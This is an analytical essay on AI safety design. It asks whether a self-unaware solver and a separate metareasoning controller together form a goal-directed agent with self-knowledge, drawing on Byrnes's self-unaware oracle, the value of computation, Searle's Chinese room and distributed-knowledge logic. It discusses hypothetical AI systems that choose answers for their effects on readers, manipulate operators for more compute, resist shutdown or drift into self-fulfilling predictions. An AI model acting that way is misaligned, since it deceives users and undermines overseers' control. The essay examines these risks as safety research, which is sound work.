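# Whether a solver without self-knowledge and its outside controller together form a goal-directed agent

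## What a solver, an outside controller and a self-model are

Some proposed designs for advanced AI divide the system into two parts. A powerful *solver*, which has no model of itself, produces candidate answers to a problem. A separate, smaller *controller* decides what the solver computes next and when it stops. Supporters say this puts the system's self-knowledge where people can inspect it. Critics say the two parts together are an agent that knows itself, so dividing the system removes neither the agency nor the self-knowledge.

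The *composite* is the solver and the controller taken as one system. A *self-model* is a representation that a system uses of its own abilities, state, outputs or situation. For example, a program that stores its own error rate and checks it before acting has a small self-model. A system without a self-model is *self-ignorant*. None of these terms implies consciousness.

Steve Byrnes's proposed "self-unaware oracle", a question-answering AI that does not represent itself, belongs to this family of designs. The concepts behind these designs are much older and come from research on human memory and on programs that play board games.

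### Reasoning about a problem and reasoning about the reasoning

A student learning a list of items for an exam keeps judging how well she knows each one, and uses those judgments to decide which items need more time. Learning the items is *object-level* reasoning, which is about the problem. Judging her progress and deciding how to spend her study time are *meta-level* reasoning, which is about the object-level reasoning.

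Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave this division the form that most later writers use. In *monitoring*, information about the object-level process flows up to the meta-level. In *control*, information flows down from the meta-level and starts, continues or ends something at the object level. They compare the two flows to a telephone handset, with one end for listening and the other for speaking. Control gives the meta-level no information about the object level, so a meta-level that steers also needs monitoring.

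The meta-level contains a model of the object level, which has no model of the meta-level. Nelson and Narens rely on a 1970 argument by Conant and Ashby that a system needs a model of a process to steer it from one state to another. The proposed AI designs exploit the object level's lack of a model, since a process can apparently do its work under supervision without representing the supervisor.

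Nelson and Narens also describe a mechanism that monitors another without controlling it, so it gets information about the other but doesn't change it. If two mechanisms monitor and control each other, neither is the meta-level.

The upper-level model can be badly wrong and still control the lower level. Nelson and Narens recount an experiment in which college students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure of complete success on the coming test. They stopped when they felt sure, but then recalled 49% of the items.

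AI researchers adopted the same scheme and added the outside world to it. In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja distinguish a ground level, where actions happen, from the object level that chooses those actions and the meta-level that manages the choosing. Their simplest case is a planning program that always has a current best plan and can keep improving it. The metareasoner decides only whether to execute the plan or let the planner continue. Cox and Raja point out that it can make this decision without perceiving the ground level. It needs information about the planner and about how much is lost by waiting.

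In most of this literature, the two levels sit inside one mind or one program. *Metamemory* is about people, and *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) presents metareasoning as a way of dividing up a single "agent program". The outside controller discussed here is an *external metareasoner*, which puts the meta-level in a separate component. Engineers have built some of these. In *MetaCtrl*, for example, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) attached a small trained controller to language models without changing the models' weights. The older vocabulary does not settle whether such a pair is one agent, because psychologists started with a single person and then distinguished two levels within that person.

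### The value of computation

A controller has to decide whether more thinking is worth the time it takes. Decision theory can treat a step of reasoning as an action like any other and value it by how much it will improve the final decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who both wrote about it in 1968. Good wanted to use it to control search in chess. Russell and Wefald built a game-playing program on the idea in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), and in 1991 they developed it into a general theory called *rational metareasoning*.

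The central quantity is the *value of computation*: the expected improvement in the final decision from one more step of reasoning, minus the cost of the step. For a controller that looks a single step ahead, it comes to

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{worth of the best option after } c\big] - \text{worth of the best option now} - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $c$ is the step under consideration and the first term is an average over the ways the step might turn out. The rule that goes with it, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets it out, is to take the step with the highest value, and when no step has positive value, to stop and act on the best option in hand. It follows that a step which cannot change the final choice is worth less than nothing, however interesting its result, because it still costs something.

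A small example will serve from here on. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The solver has an answer that is right with probability 0.60. Another pass over the problem would raise the probability to 0.75, at a cost of 0.05. The value of that pass is

$$0.75 - 0.60 - 0.05 = +0.10$$

and the controller continues. The pass after that would raise the probability only to 0.78, for the same cost:

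$$0.78 - 0.75 - 0.05 = -0.02$$

so the controller stops and releases the answer. Adding up the totals gives the same verdict.

| Extra passes | Chance that the answer is right | Total cost | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The verdict "continue" is more reliable here than "stop". Suppose that a third pass would raise the probability to 0.90. The second and third passes would then add 0.15, more than the 0.10 deducted for running them, and a controller that looked only one pass ahead would stop too soon. Russell and Wefald call the one-step assumption "untenable in general". Hay and colleagues show that whenever the one-step rule continues, the best possible policy does too, but that the one-step rule often stops too early, because it can take several computations to change a decision. The running example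 therefore assumes that no large gain lies beyond the second pass.

The method worked well in the board game Othello even with that flaw. Russell and Wefald's program soundly beat a standard search routine, alpha-beta. Both used the same function for judging positions, so the advantage came from better choices about what to search. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) reports on a refined version, which won six games to two against an alpha-beta opponent that looked six moves deep. It examined about 76,000 positions to the opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference in positions examined.

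### Why the probabilities are facts about the solver

The figures 0.60 and 0.75 depend on the solver as well as the problem, so they don't measure how hard the problem is. If a stronger solver's first answer to the same problem is right with probability 0.96, another pass can add at most 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 deducted for it. The right decision then changes to stopping after the first answer.

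A made-up example shows how the 0.75 could arise. Suppose another pass repairs a wrong answer 45% of the time and spoils a right one 5% of the time. The pass then turns 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 of the cases from wrong to right and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 from right to wrong, which raises the share of right answers from 0.60 to 0.75. Both rates describe how this solver behaves when it goes back over its own work. Wen and colleagues note that real reasoning models also sometimes abandon a correct solution after prolonged deliberation. The example illustrates their more general point that how much computation a problem demands depends on the reasoner's capability and on how far it has already got.

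The early metareasoning researchers said openly where such figures come from. Russell and Wefald wrote that one can compute the value of a search step "directly from a model of the base-level problem-solver". *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, which applied the method in a medical setting, describes giving an agent "incomplete characterizations of problem-solving performance" so that it can set its own level of effort. The same research programme produced Protos, described in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*. Protos kept its subject expertise in large probabilistic networks, and a metareasoner used information about the progress of the work to decide when to halt.

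So whoever holds the 0.60 and the 0.75 holds part of a self-model. The engineers might hold them. If they measure the solver in advance and write in a fixed rule, such as "run one extra pass, then stop", neither the solver nor the controller needs to represent anything about the solver while it runs. But a fixed rule can't adapt, so it wastes a pass whenever the first answer is already at 0.96. For the decision to fit the case, something inside the system has to carry the information. That information doesn't have to be explicit numbers. The controller in *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), which is built from a language model, weighs its options by qualitative judgement.

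Whether the 0.60 counts as self-knowledge depends on what one counts as the system. For the controller alone, it is a fact about something else, much as a doctor's knowledge of a patient's heart is not self-knowledge. If the solver and controller are counted as a single system, it is self-knowledge, because the system then contains a representation of its own performance. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics comes from this difference in viewpoint.

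### Four kinds of self-knowledge

There are several kinds of self-knowledge, even within human memory. Nelson and Narens compared people's predictions of how easy an item will be to learn, their judgements of how well they have learned it, and their feeling that they know something they cannot currently recall. These were not highly correlated with one another. For an AI system, the list has to include more than knowledge of its own memory. Cox and Raja say that metareasoning rests on an agent's picture of itself, its capacities, and its relationships to other agents. These are very different kinds of knowledge, and we have to distinguish them in the dispute about solvers and controllers.

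Knowledge of *ability* covers how good the system is at a given kind of problem and how much an extra pass usually helps. It changes slowly and can be collected as statistics over past runs. Knowledge of *current state* goes out of date with every step of a run, since it covers which candidate answer the solver holds, what it has tried, how promising its current approach looks, and how much of the budget remains.

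A third kind is about the system's *outputs and their effects*. A system has it if it represents what happens to its answers, such as who reads them, what those people do next, and perhaps how their actions alter the next question it receives. Safety researchers begin to worry at this point, because a system that can predict the effects of its answers has what it needs to choose them for those effects rather than for their correctness. The fourth kind is knowledge of the system's *situation*. A system has it if it represents that it is an AI, that people run and oversee it, and that they could retrain it or switch it off. Such a system could in principle behave differently when it is observed.

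The running example needs the first two, facts about ability and facts about current state. The fact about ability is that another pass repairs many more answers than it spoils. The facts about current state are that the present answer stands at 0.60, and at 0.75 one pass later. The arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone reading the answer or on the solver being a machine under supervision, so it would give the same results for a student with a stopwatch.

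The controller doesn't need the third kind of self-knowledge, knowledge of outputs and their effects, because somebody else has set the value of a correct answer (1) and the penalty for a pass (0.05). If it had to work out how bad a wrong answer would be in a particular case, it would have to represent what people will do with the answer. The example shows that a controller can do useful work with the other two kinds alone, but it is a toy example and doesn't show that a controller for long and messy tasks could manage with so little.

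### Two claims, one sentence

The critics' complaint, that the two parts together are an agent that knows itself, makes two claims in one breath.

1. The composite is a goal-directed agent. In the sense used here, that means its choices would change if it learned that they had different consequences for some outcome. Rival definitions exist, and some are a good deal stricter.
2. The composite has full self-knowledge, which is to say all four kinds.

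Goal-directedness and self-knowledge can occur separately. A chess program that rejects its preferred move after finding that the move loses is responding to consequences for an outcome, but it may have no representation of itself as a program that somebody runs. Conversely, monitoring software in a data centre could have a complete and accurate record of its own hardware, its workload, its reports and the staff who read them, but no power to choose anything. It would be the spy in Nelson and Narens's scheme, with extensive self-knowledge but not much agency.

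The second claim also requires less unity than the first. The controller's model of the solver counts as *self*-knowledge only if the two components form one system, and many things, such as cars, are single systems without being agents.

The composite in the running example separates the two claims. Suppose the controller received a new estimate that another pass would raise the probability of a right answer only to 0.62. The pass would then be worth 0.62 − 0.60 − 0.05 = −0.03, and the controller would stop instead of continuing. Its choice depends on the consequences for an outcome, a right answer in few passes, so the composite is goal-directed in a thin sense by the definition above, and a supporter of the design may have to grant this. The composite also has two of the four kinds of self-knowledge, and a critic who accepts the example still has to explain how it gets the other two.

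## The case for putting all self-knowledge in a small controller

AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes described the self-unaware oracle in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (July 2019), which he labelled preliminary brainstorming. He proposed training a system to predict missing pieces of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. To predict well, the system has to build a *world-model*, an internal picture of what exists and how things affect one another. People would then question the world-model and act on the answers themselves.

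The unusual requirement is that the world-model must not specially mark anything as the system itself, its parts or its effects. Suppose the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. Its world-model may include news that some AI project uses that computer, but no entry is labeled "me", so the system never concludes that it is that project. This is weaker than strict self-ignorance, because the entry about the project does represent the system.

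### Why an oracle with no "me" would not steer the world

To get a cure for cancer, Byrnes would have the system search its world-model for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years. The output might describe a scientist who combines two known therapies. The program writes this to disk and stops, and people then try the combination.

A system that picked its answers for their effects on readers might, for instance, persuade the operators to give it more computing power. To pick answers this way, the system has to represent that a certain text will be its output and that people will react to it. Byrnes's world-model can't represent that a text will be its own output, so he thinks manipulation, deception and self-preservation are impossible.

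Byrnes refined this in the comments under the post by separating two ways a process can get good results more often than chance. Bacteria stumble on something that works and evolution repeats it, while people foresee that something will work and do it the first time. A chess program also has foresight, but only about moves and positions, not about computer chips, power supplies or people. He argued that foresight about the real world requires a world-model and the knowledge that the program's own operations are events in that world. The disasters that safety researchers fear, such as an AI seizing the power grid to stay switched on, take a long series of steps that a process without foresight would almost never find.

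One commenter was not reassured and offered a counterexample. A program built to fill its memory with zeros happens to exploit a security hole and starts writing zeros into other programs' memory. It then happens to send network messages that bring back more zeros, and ends up flooding the internet with junk traffic. The program never represents itself or the internet. This would take a lot of luck, but the commenter pointed out that evolution also works without foresight and has produced some very complicated results. I think the example refutes the broad claim that a system without self-knowledge can't do harm. It is weaker against the narrower claim about planned steering, and a system that stops learning before anyone asks it questions can't build on a long run of lucky attempts.

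Repeated questions create a different problem. Once newspapers report the cancer cure, the world-model will include the famous oracle in Mexico. If someone then asks about Alzheimer's disease, the system might answer that the scientists in Mexico will consult their oracle and learn of a particular treatment. That answer depends on what the system predicts an oracle would say, and if it wrongly predicts a manipulative oracle, people get a manipulative answer. Byrnes thought this error very unlikely but still suggested asking only for scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to AI oracles.

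### Two things that steering needs

Another commenter suggested a different way to keep the system from steering, by preventing any information about its effects from getting back to it. The commenter doubted that this would work in practice, citing a former job at an advertising-data company. The company had removed personal details well enough to meet the European legal standard, but staff later found that they could still narrow any customer down to about three people.

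Byrnes replied that steering takes two things:

1. knowledge of what the system itself is doing, such as "I wrote 0 into register X" or "I am thinking about turtles";
2. knowledge of what this causes, such as programmers reading the register and changing their behaviour.

A system with knowledge of both what it is doing and the effects can learn how its own decisions affect the rest of the world. The commenter wanted to remove knowledge of the effects, which means removing every trace of the system from its data. Byrnes wanted to leave the data alone and remove knowledge of what the system is doing. He saw this as a software design problem, closer to computer security than to data cleaning.

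He would remove a lot of self-knowledge from the solver, including knowledge of its current state, such as "I am thinking about turtles." The controller in the running example used that kind of knowledge to decide whether another pass was worth 0.05. A solver without it can't make that decision for itself, so something else has to.

### Whether anyone could build it

The main objection in the thread is that nobody knows how to build a self-unaware oracle. The commenter who raised it agreed that such a system would probably avoid the problems of agency, but saw no way to tell in advance whether a given design would be self-unaware. A system that affects the world will often predict the world better if it represents that fact, so training for good prediction may produce an unintended self-model. Byrnes had offered a brain-like algorithm as one example of a self-unaware system, and the commenter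 pointed out that this sounds like a description of humans, who are self-aware.

Byrnes conceded a point about another of his examples, an ideal predictor that considers every computable rule for continuing the data and favours the simplest rules that fit. He had said that its world-model would not contain the statement that it was such a machine. After the exchange, he added a correction saying that the machine only selects a predictive program, and that program might be self-aware even if the machine is not.

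He then described a design he called possible but unrealistic. Engineers write down a vast collection of candidate world-models, none of which contains anything flagged as "me" or "my actions". A simple controller outside the models runs each one forward, compares its prediction with the next piece of data, and raises or lowers its probability. After enough data, the controller outputs the best model. Byrnes also hoped for a formal guarantee that variables about the world would stay separate from variables about the system. He thought this might be done with a check similar to automatic type-checking, which stops a program from using one kind of data where another belongs. He admitted he didn't know how to program the separation, or whether a strong world-modeller could work with it.

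This reply doesn't fully meet the objection. A type-check can only separate variables that somebody has labelled. If a neural network forms a representation of the system during training, that representation has no label, and the network may still use it. Byrnes later suggested fixing all the training data before training starts. This helps because the data then can't contain the outputs of a system that doesn't exist yet, but it could still contain plenty of text about similar systems.

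Another commenter thought that a system is an agent if it chooses its outputs by their predicted consequences, and that merely storing the sentence "I am running on this computer" wouldn't make it one, so self-awareness was the wrong thing to worry about. Byrnes found that reasonable but still wanted to remove self-knowledge, partly because he hoped that engineers could rigorously verify its absence even without understanding in detail how the world-modeller worked.

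### From the oracle to an outside controller

The controller in Byrnes's unrealistic design only updates probabilities. In a footnote he came closer to describing an external metareasoner. Without a reward signal, he wrote, engineers might have to write their own mechanism to direct the system's attention to whatever needs extra accuracy. He expected they could put this in by hand, but he wasn't confident.

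If some mechanism has to direct the solver's work anyway, it could also hold all the knowledge about how that work is going. Byrnes never made this argument in full, but his proposal and the research on metareasoning together support a five-step version of it.

1. *Capable reasoning benefits from self-monitoring.* This is an empirical claim. The Othello program of Russell and Wefald supports it for one board game. Byrnes came to suspect that it holds for world-models too. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, which he published two weeks after the oracle post, he wrote that it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. He also noted that a botanist and an entomologist learn different things from the same picture of a garden. People's goals direct what they learn, and a system without such goals needs some other guide. He had no measurements for either point.

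2. *Something outside the reasoner can do the monitoring.* That this is possible is a conceptual point, and the running example is enough to make it, since its arithmetic comes out the same whoever does it. How much of the benefit survives the move is an empirical question. A controller sees only what passes through the *interface*, meaning everything that can pass between solver and controller in either direction, and useful signs of trouble may stay inside the solver.

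3. *The outside part can be far smaller than the solver.* This is empirical as well. There is a reason to expect it, because judging whether work is going well often takes less than doing the work. The solver in the example has to understand the problem, while the controller needs only the current chance of a right answer, the rates at which a pass repairs and spoils answers, and the cost of a pass. Whether real controllers stay small on long and varied tasks is a matter for measurement.

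4. *People can read, log, replace and test a small part that has few permitted actions.* This is partly conceptual. The example controller can do only two things, order another pass or release the answer, so a complete log of its run has two entries: continue at 0.60, stop at 0.75. An auditor can redo both sums. Engineers can swap in the fixed rule "run one extra pass, then stop" and see whether the answers get worse. They can also feed the controller invented figures. If it receives a forecast that the next pass will raise 0.75 to 0.90, it ought to continue, because 0.90 − 0.75 − 0.05 = +0.10. Whether people could understand a trained controller this well is an empirical question, and inspection has limits even for small parts.

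5. *So the system's self-knowledge has a known location.* This is the conclusion, and it is conceptual. It follows only if the solver has no self-model of its own. If the solver has formed one in training, inspectors know where one store of self-knowledge is and may be missing the other.

The argument is therefore still open to the objection from the comment thread, but it does answer the complaint that self-ignorance makes a system worse at its job. The solver and controller together get the benefits of monitoring, and the solver itself still needs no self-knowledge.

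It also extends Byrnes's point about the two things steering needs. The table shows which kind of knowledge each component has if the design works as intended.

| | Knowledge of the system's own doings | Knowledge of what causes what in the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's oracle, or a solver like it | no | yes |
| Controller in the running example | yes | no |
| A system that can steer through its answers | yes | yes |

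The solver might have an excellent model of how doctors respond to medical advice but no representation of itself as giving any. The controller has a record of every pass and every released answer, but it doesn't model doctors. On this view, neither part can choose an answer for its effect on the reader. I think this is the strongest argument for the design, and it depends heavily on the two parts exchanging little information.

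### What Byrnes has said since

Byrnes withdrew the main requirement almost at once. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* he called isolating the world-model "entirely unnecessary", because he had come to think that a predictor could be safe even with self-knowledge. He reasoned that training changes the predictor so that it would have done better on data it has already seen, which doesn't push it to make future data easier to predict. He added further conditions, including that engineers stop all learning before anyone asks a question. He soon became less confident in this argument, and later that August *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* described how a predictor that interacts with people could build those interactions into its world-model and start giving manipulative answers.

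Byrnes has since lost interest in this direction, mainly because he doubts that it leads to very capable AI. By 2021 he thought that prediction alone probably wouldn't be enough and that such AI would need reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In an August 2026 comment on *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*, he wrote that there is a lot to be said for imitation learning in terms of safety, but that it doesn't reach superhuman capabilities. None of the posts he published between December 2025 and the end of August 2026 has a title about the self-unaware oracle.

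In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), his fullest look back, he called the term "self-awareness" his first and biggest mistake. He had really wanted to rule out a program that performs some operation because of its expected effects outside the program. He gave the example of a predictor that has to predict its own internal activity along with everything else. It would be self-aware in a sense, but it might predict that activity without trying to change it. This supports the case for a controller that needs self-knowledge to do its job. It also means that an inspector learns less from finding where the self-knowledge is than the five-step argument suggests.

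The same post contains a warning that applies to outside controllers. Suppose people secretly watch a program's predictions of share prices. When it repeatedly predicts that a share will rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its predictions of a rise therefore tend to come true, while its predictions of a fall often don't, so it gradually learns to stop predicting falls. This happens even though nobody wanted self-fulfilling predictions and the program has no information that anyone is watching.

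Byrnes listed three ways to avoid the problem: stop the predictor's learning before using it, keep the results of its users' actions out of its data, or tell it what they did. The third would give a solver without self-knowledge the knowledge that the design is meant to keep from it. So if a controller reads the solver's work and people act on the released answers, the solver has to stop learning or never see the results of those actions.

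Byrnes also did not think that examining the predictor alone could establish the safety of a whole AI. By 2021 he saw the predictor as one "gear" in a larger AI that also makes plans and learns from rewards. Showing that the gear was harmless would be an "infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole AI was, and he expected the whole to be dangerously misaligned by default. That expectation doesn't automatically apply to a solver with a controller that only decides when to stop, because such a controller is a much more modest addition than a planner with rewards.

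## The case that solver and controller together are one agent

Supporters argue that neither the solver nor the controller can steer the world through its answers on its own. Critics reply that a system can have properties that none of its parts has, just as an aeroplane can fly although none of its components can. Examining the parts separately therefore can't show that the composite isn't an agent, or that it lacks self-knowledge.

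### The systems reply and Searle's answer

The best-known argument of this kind comes from a dispute about whether computers can understand language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

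According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands the stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on this view, the thought experiment makes us look for understanding in the wrong agent. Critics of the divided AI design can likewise argue that we can infer as little about the composite from the solver's lack of a self-model as we can about the room from the man's ignorance of Chinese.

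Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders held that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the English subsystem knows the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also objected that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between are enough for understanding, a stomach might understand things too, because at some level of description it processes information.

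In an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, a defender of the systems reply argued that it rests on an ordinary distinction between levels, and that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" makes the rest of the system sound trivial. This objection has some force for the solver and controller, because the controller's choices affect which answer comes out.

Searle's memorising move is a weak objection to the claim that the composite is an agent. If engineers rewrote the solver and controller as a single program that did the same calculations, it would make the same choices as the pair, and those choices would depend on their consequences in the same way. Searle could deny that either version understands anything, but agency in this thin sense doesn't require understanding.

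Searle's demand for an argument applies here. He objected that the systems reply begs the question "by insisting without argument that the system must understand". A whole can have properties that its parts lack, but that doesn't show that the solver and controller together are a goal-directed agent. Critics who call them one agent also need a criterion that rules out some combinations. If passing information between two components were enough to make them one agent, the solver and controller would also form one agent with everyone who reads their answers.

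### Three conditions for agency

List and Philip Pettit, philosophers who study companies and countries, gave an account of agency in a 2011 book, and List (2021) applies it to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. On this account, an agent has states that represent how things are and states that encode how it would like things to be, and it can act on its environment on the basis of both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that List and Pettit treat these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. The conditions do not include consciousness or a self-model.

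Together, the solver and controller easily meet the condition that an agent must have states that represent the world. The solver represents the problem and, in Byrnes's design, much else about the world. The controller represents the chance that the current answer is right and how another pass would change that chance.

*States that motivate.* The controller assigns a value of 1 to a right answer and subtracts 0.05 for each pass, and these numbers determine whether it continues. Engineers chose them, but List doesn't think such outside influence rules out agency. He compares designers to parents, who help shape a person without making her any less an agent. A controller with the fixed rule "run one extra pass, then stop" is a harder case. Nothing in it represents the value of an answer, because the engineers did the weighing beforehand. Unless the solver has goals of its own, that controller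 and solver together seem to lack states that motivate.

*The capacity to act on both.* For the controller, the solver is part of the environment, and ordering a pass is an action on it. If we count the two as one system, the pass happens inside the system, much like a person's thinking, and the system's only action on its environment is to release an answer. This is a very narrow kind of action, but the composite releases its answer at 0.75 because of what it represents and values, so it meets the condition.

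The controller in the running example also meets all three conditions by itself, in an environment consisting only of the solver, so the composite's thin agency need not come from combining the two. Combining them does extend what the controller can do, since it can't answer a medical question without the solver.

In other cases the whole has an attitude that no part shares. List cites formal results showing that a group's judgements can differ from those of all its members. Suppose a committee of three approves a project if it is legal, affordable and safe. One member thinks the project is illegal, another thinks it is too expensive, and the third thinks it is unsafe, so each condition is accepted by two votes to one. If the committee votes on the conditions separately and then draws the conclusion, it approves a project that every member would reject. Something similar can happen with goals.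 Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a pair of learning components can behave as a single agent pursuing a reward that neither component maximises.

Supporters can also draw on List's account. He says that workers on strike and villagers who provide a public good together cooperate without forming a group agent, because the individuals remain the agents. He argues that we are justified in treating a company as an agent, at least provisionally, because we can't explain its behaviour otherwise. The composite in the running example doesn't need that treatment, because we can explain everything it does by describing the controller as a small agent and the solver as its tool. Eric Drexler, who proposed the services model, likewise denies that composites of AI services are unified agents. The case for one agent would be stronger for a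 composite whose behaviour on long tasks nobody could predict by studying the parts separately.

### What the two parts know between them

The three conditions don't settle what the composite knows about itself. To address this question, critics can use the concept of *distributed knowledge* from *epistemic logic*, the formal study of knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) introduced the concept for networks of computers. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that any member knows would know that fact.

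The standard way to make this exact, which Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, also use, is to consider which situations a member's information leaves open. The member knows a fact if it holds in all of them. For a group, we keep only the situations that every member's information leaves open. In the notation of Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*,

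$$\sim_G \;=\; \bigcap_{a \in G} \sim_a$$

$$s \models D_G\,\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \varphi \text{ holds in every situation } t \text{ with } s \sim_G t$$

where $s \sim_a t$ means that member $a$ cannot tell situation $s$ from situation $t$, and $D_G\,\varphi$ means that group $G$ has distributed knowledge of $\varphi$.

Suppose that a scheduler in the data centre ends any run that exceeds its computing budget and deletes everything the run has not yet released. The solver learned this rule from manuals in its training data, but it has no information about how much computing this run has used. The controller tracks usage and has detected that the run is over budget, but it has no information about the scheduler's rule.

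| Situation | Open for the solver? | Open for the controller? | Open for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over budget, and the scheduler ends the run | yes | yes | yes |
| Over budget, and the scheduler lets it continue | no | yes | no |
| Within budget, and the scheduler ends the run anyway | yes | no | no |
| Within budget, and the scheduler lets it continue | yes | no | no |

Only one situation remains in the last column, and in it the scheduler ends the run. The composite therefore has distributed knowledge that the scheduler will end this run. The solver doesn't know this because it can't rule out that the run is within budget, and the controller doesn't know it because it can't rule out a lenient scheduler. Critics were looking for a fact like this, which is about the system's own situation and follows only from what the parts know together.

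But this is a weak sense of "know". *Reasoning About Knowledge* describes its notion of knowledge as external, meaning that a system's designer ascribes it to the components. The components needn't compute what they know or be able to answer questions about it. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, call distributed knowledge hypothetical because the members only need to be able to learn the fact by combining their information.

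Ågotnes and Wáng think that even this can mislead. Suppose the combined information of the solver and controller establishes that "the scheduler will end this run, and the solver does not know it". If the controller shares its information, the solver learns that the run will end, and the second half of the statement becomes false. The solver can learn that the statement *was* true, but it can never know the statement while it is true. Ågotnes and Wáng therefore use a separate operator for what holds after the members have shared everything. They suggest that distributed knowledge can be read as what an outsider would know with access to everything the members know. On that reading, the composite's distributed self-knowledge is what an inspector with complete access to both parts could work out, and the composite itself may be unable to use any of it.

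### When the composite can act on the fact

*Reasoning About Knowledge* points out that an agent that has to act on its knowledge must be able to compute it. Halpern and Moses make a related point about computer networks, where each processor can act only on its own local information. In their example, processors are deadlocked, stuck waiting for one another. The network has distributed knowledge of the deadlock from the start, but a detection algorithm is still needed to combine the information so that at least one processor knows about it.

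The running example shows how the gap can cause a loss. Suppose the run is over budget, its first answer is worth 0.60, and the scheduler will end the run before another pass can finish. The controller doesn't know the rule, so it values the pass at +0.10 and orders it. The scheduler then deletes the unreleased answer, and the composite loses both the answer and the 0.05 deducted for the pass. If the controller had known the rule, it would have valued the pass at 0 − 0.60 − 0.05 = −0.65 and released the answer at once. The table compares four arrangements.

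| Arrangement | Who knows the run will end? | Controller's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts share nothing about the budget | neither | another pass | −0.05 |
| The controller tells the solver that the run is over budget | solver | another pass | −0.05 |
| The solver tells the controller the scheduler's rule | controller | release | 0.60 |
| Engineers make the controller release whenever it is over budget | neither | release | 0.60 |

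The direction in which information passes matters. *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (2024) shows this with servers and a customer, who learn different things depending on who passes information to whom. In the table, telling the solver doesn't help, because the solver can't release anything. Telling it would help only if it could send its conclusion back to the controller, or at least finish its work faster. The composite can use the fact only when it reaches a part whose choices can make a difference.

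Under the engineers' fixed rule, the composite does the right thing although neither part has the information that the run will end, because the engineers have tied the controller's choice to whether the run is over budget. This run would look the same if the solver had passed on the scheduler's rule instead. But if the data centre abolishes the cut-off, a controller with the fixed rule still releases the answer at 0.60, while a controller that receives word of the change from the solver orders another pass and ends with 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. Only the second composite changes its choice in response to information that the consequences have changed, as the definition of a goal-directed agent requires.

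Halpern and Moses show that if processors share a common memory and base all their knowledge on its contents, each one knows everything the group knows in the distributed sense. The gap between distributed and usable knowledge then disappears, so supporters of the divided design can't let the solver and controller work from one shared memory. With separate memories, whether the gap remains depends on how much information the interface carries, which engineers have to measure.

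The logic also overstates what the parts can do with the information they receive. In the standard model, every member knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. *Reasoning About Knowledge* says that nobody can hope to build robots that do this. A controller that receives the scheduler's rule still has to combine it with its own count, and a very small controller might fail to do so on a harder problem.

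Galimullin and Kuijer compare twelve definitions of distributed knowledge, which differ in how members share information and in whether one member or all of them must learn the fact. The definition used here counts all the information the members have, even if they could combine it only by merging their databases or neural networks. A stricter approach counts only what follows from statements the members know. The broader definition gives critics the most self-knowledge, but a solver may be unable to express much of it in a message the controller can read.

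### From one fact to full self-knowledge

The controller in the running example lacks knowledge of the system's outputs and their effects, and knowledge of the system's situation. Critics still have to supply both kinds of knowledge to show that the composite has full self-knowledge.

The critics' best point is probably that, under the supporters' own division of labour, the composite can have distributed knowledge of the effects of its answers. Suppose the controller has a record that a certain answer is about to go to a hospital, and the solver knows how doctors respond to advice of that kind. Together, these imply that the answer will lead doctors to prescribe a particular drug. The design thus gives the controller one of the two things that Byrnes said steering needs and the solver the other.

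A controller that can only order a pass or release the answer cannot use that knowledge, but one that can put questions to the solver can. A solver with no self-model could answer "What will doctors do if they read this text?" because it is an ordinary question about the world. Combined with the controller's information that the text is about to go out, the solver's answer provides everything needed for steering except a reason to steer. Valuing a right answer at 1 and a pass at −0.05 gives the controller no such reason, but it would have one if engineers rewarded it for what readers do next.

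Knowledge of the system's situation requires a link between what the two parts know. The budget example needed only a weak link, because the scheduler's rule applies to every run, but facts about a particular AI project need a stronger one. The solver in Byrnes's example may know that a project on a supercomputer in Mexico has overseers who could shut it down. If the controller knows only that it has ordered two passes, their combined information doesn't show whether this system is that project. If the controller's log also contains the computer's serial number, and the same number appears in a news story about the project in the solver's data, the combined information identifies the system. Everything the solver knows about the project then becomes distributed self-knowledge. An engineer who removed every obvious self-description could easily leave a serial number in the log.

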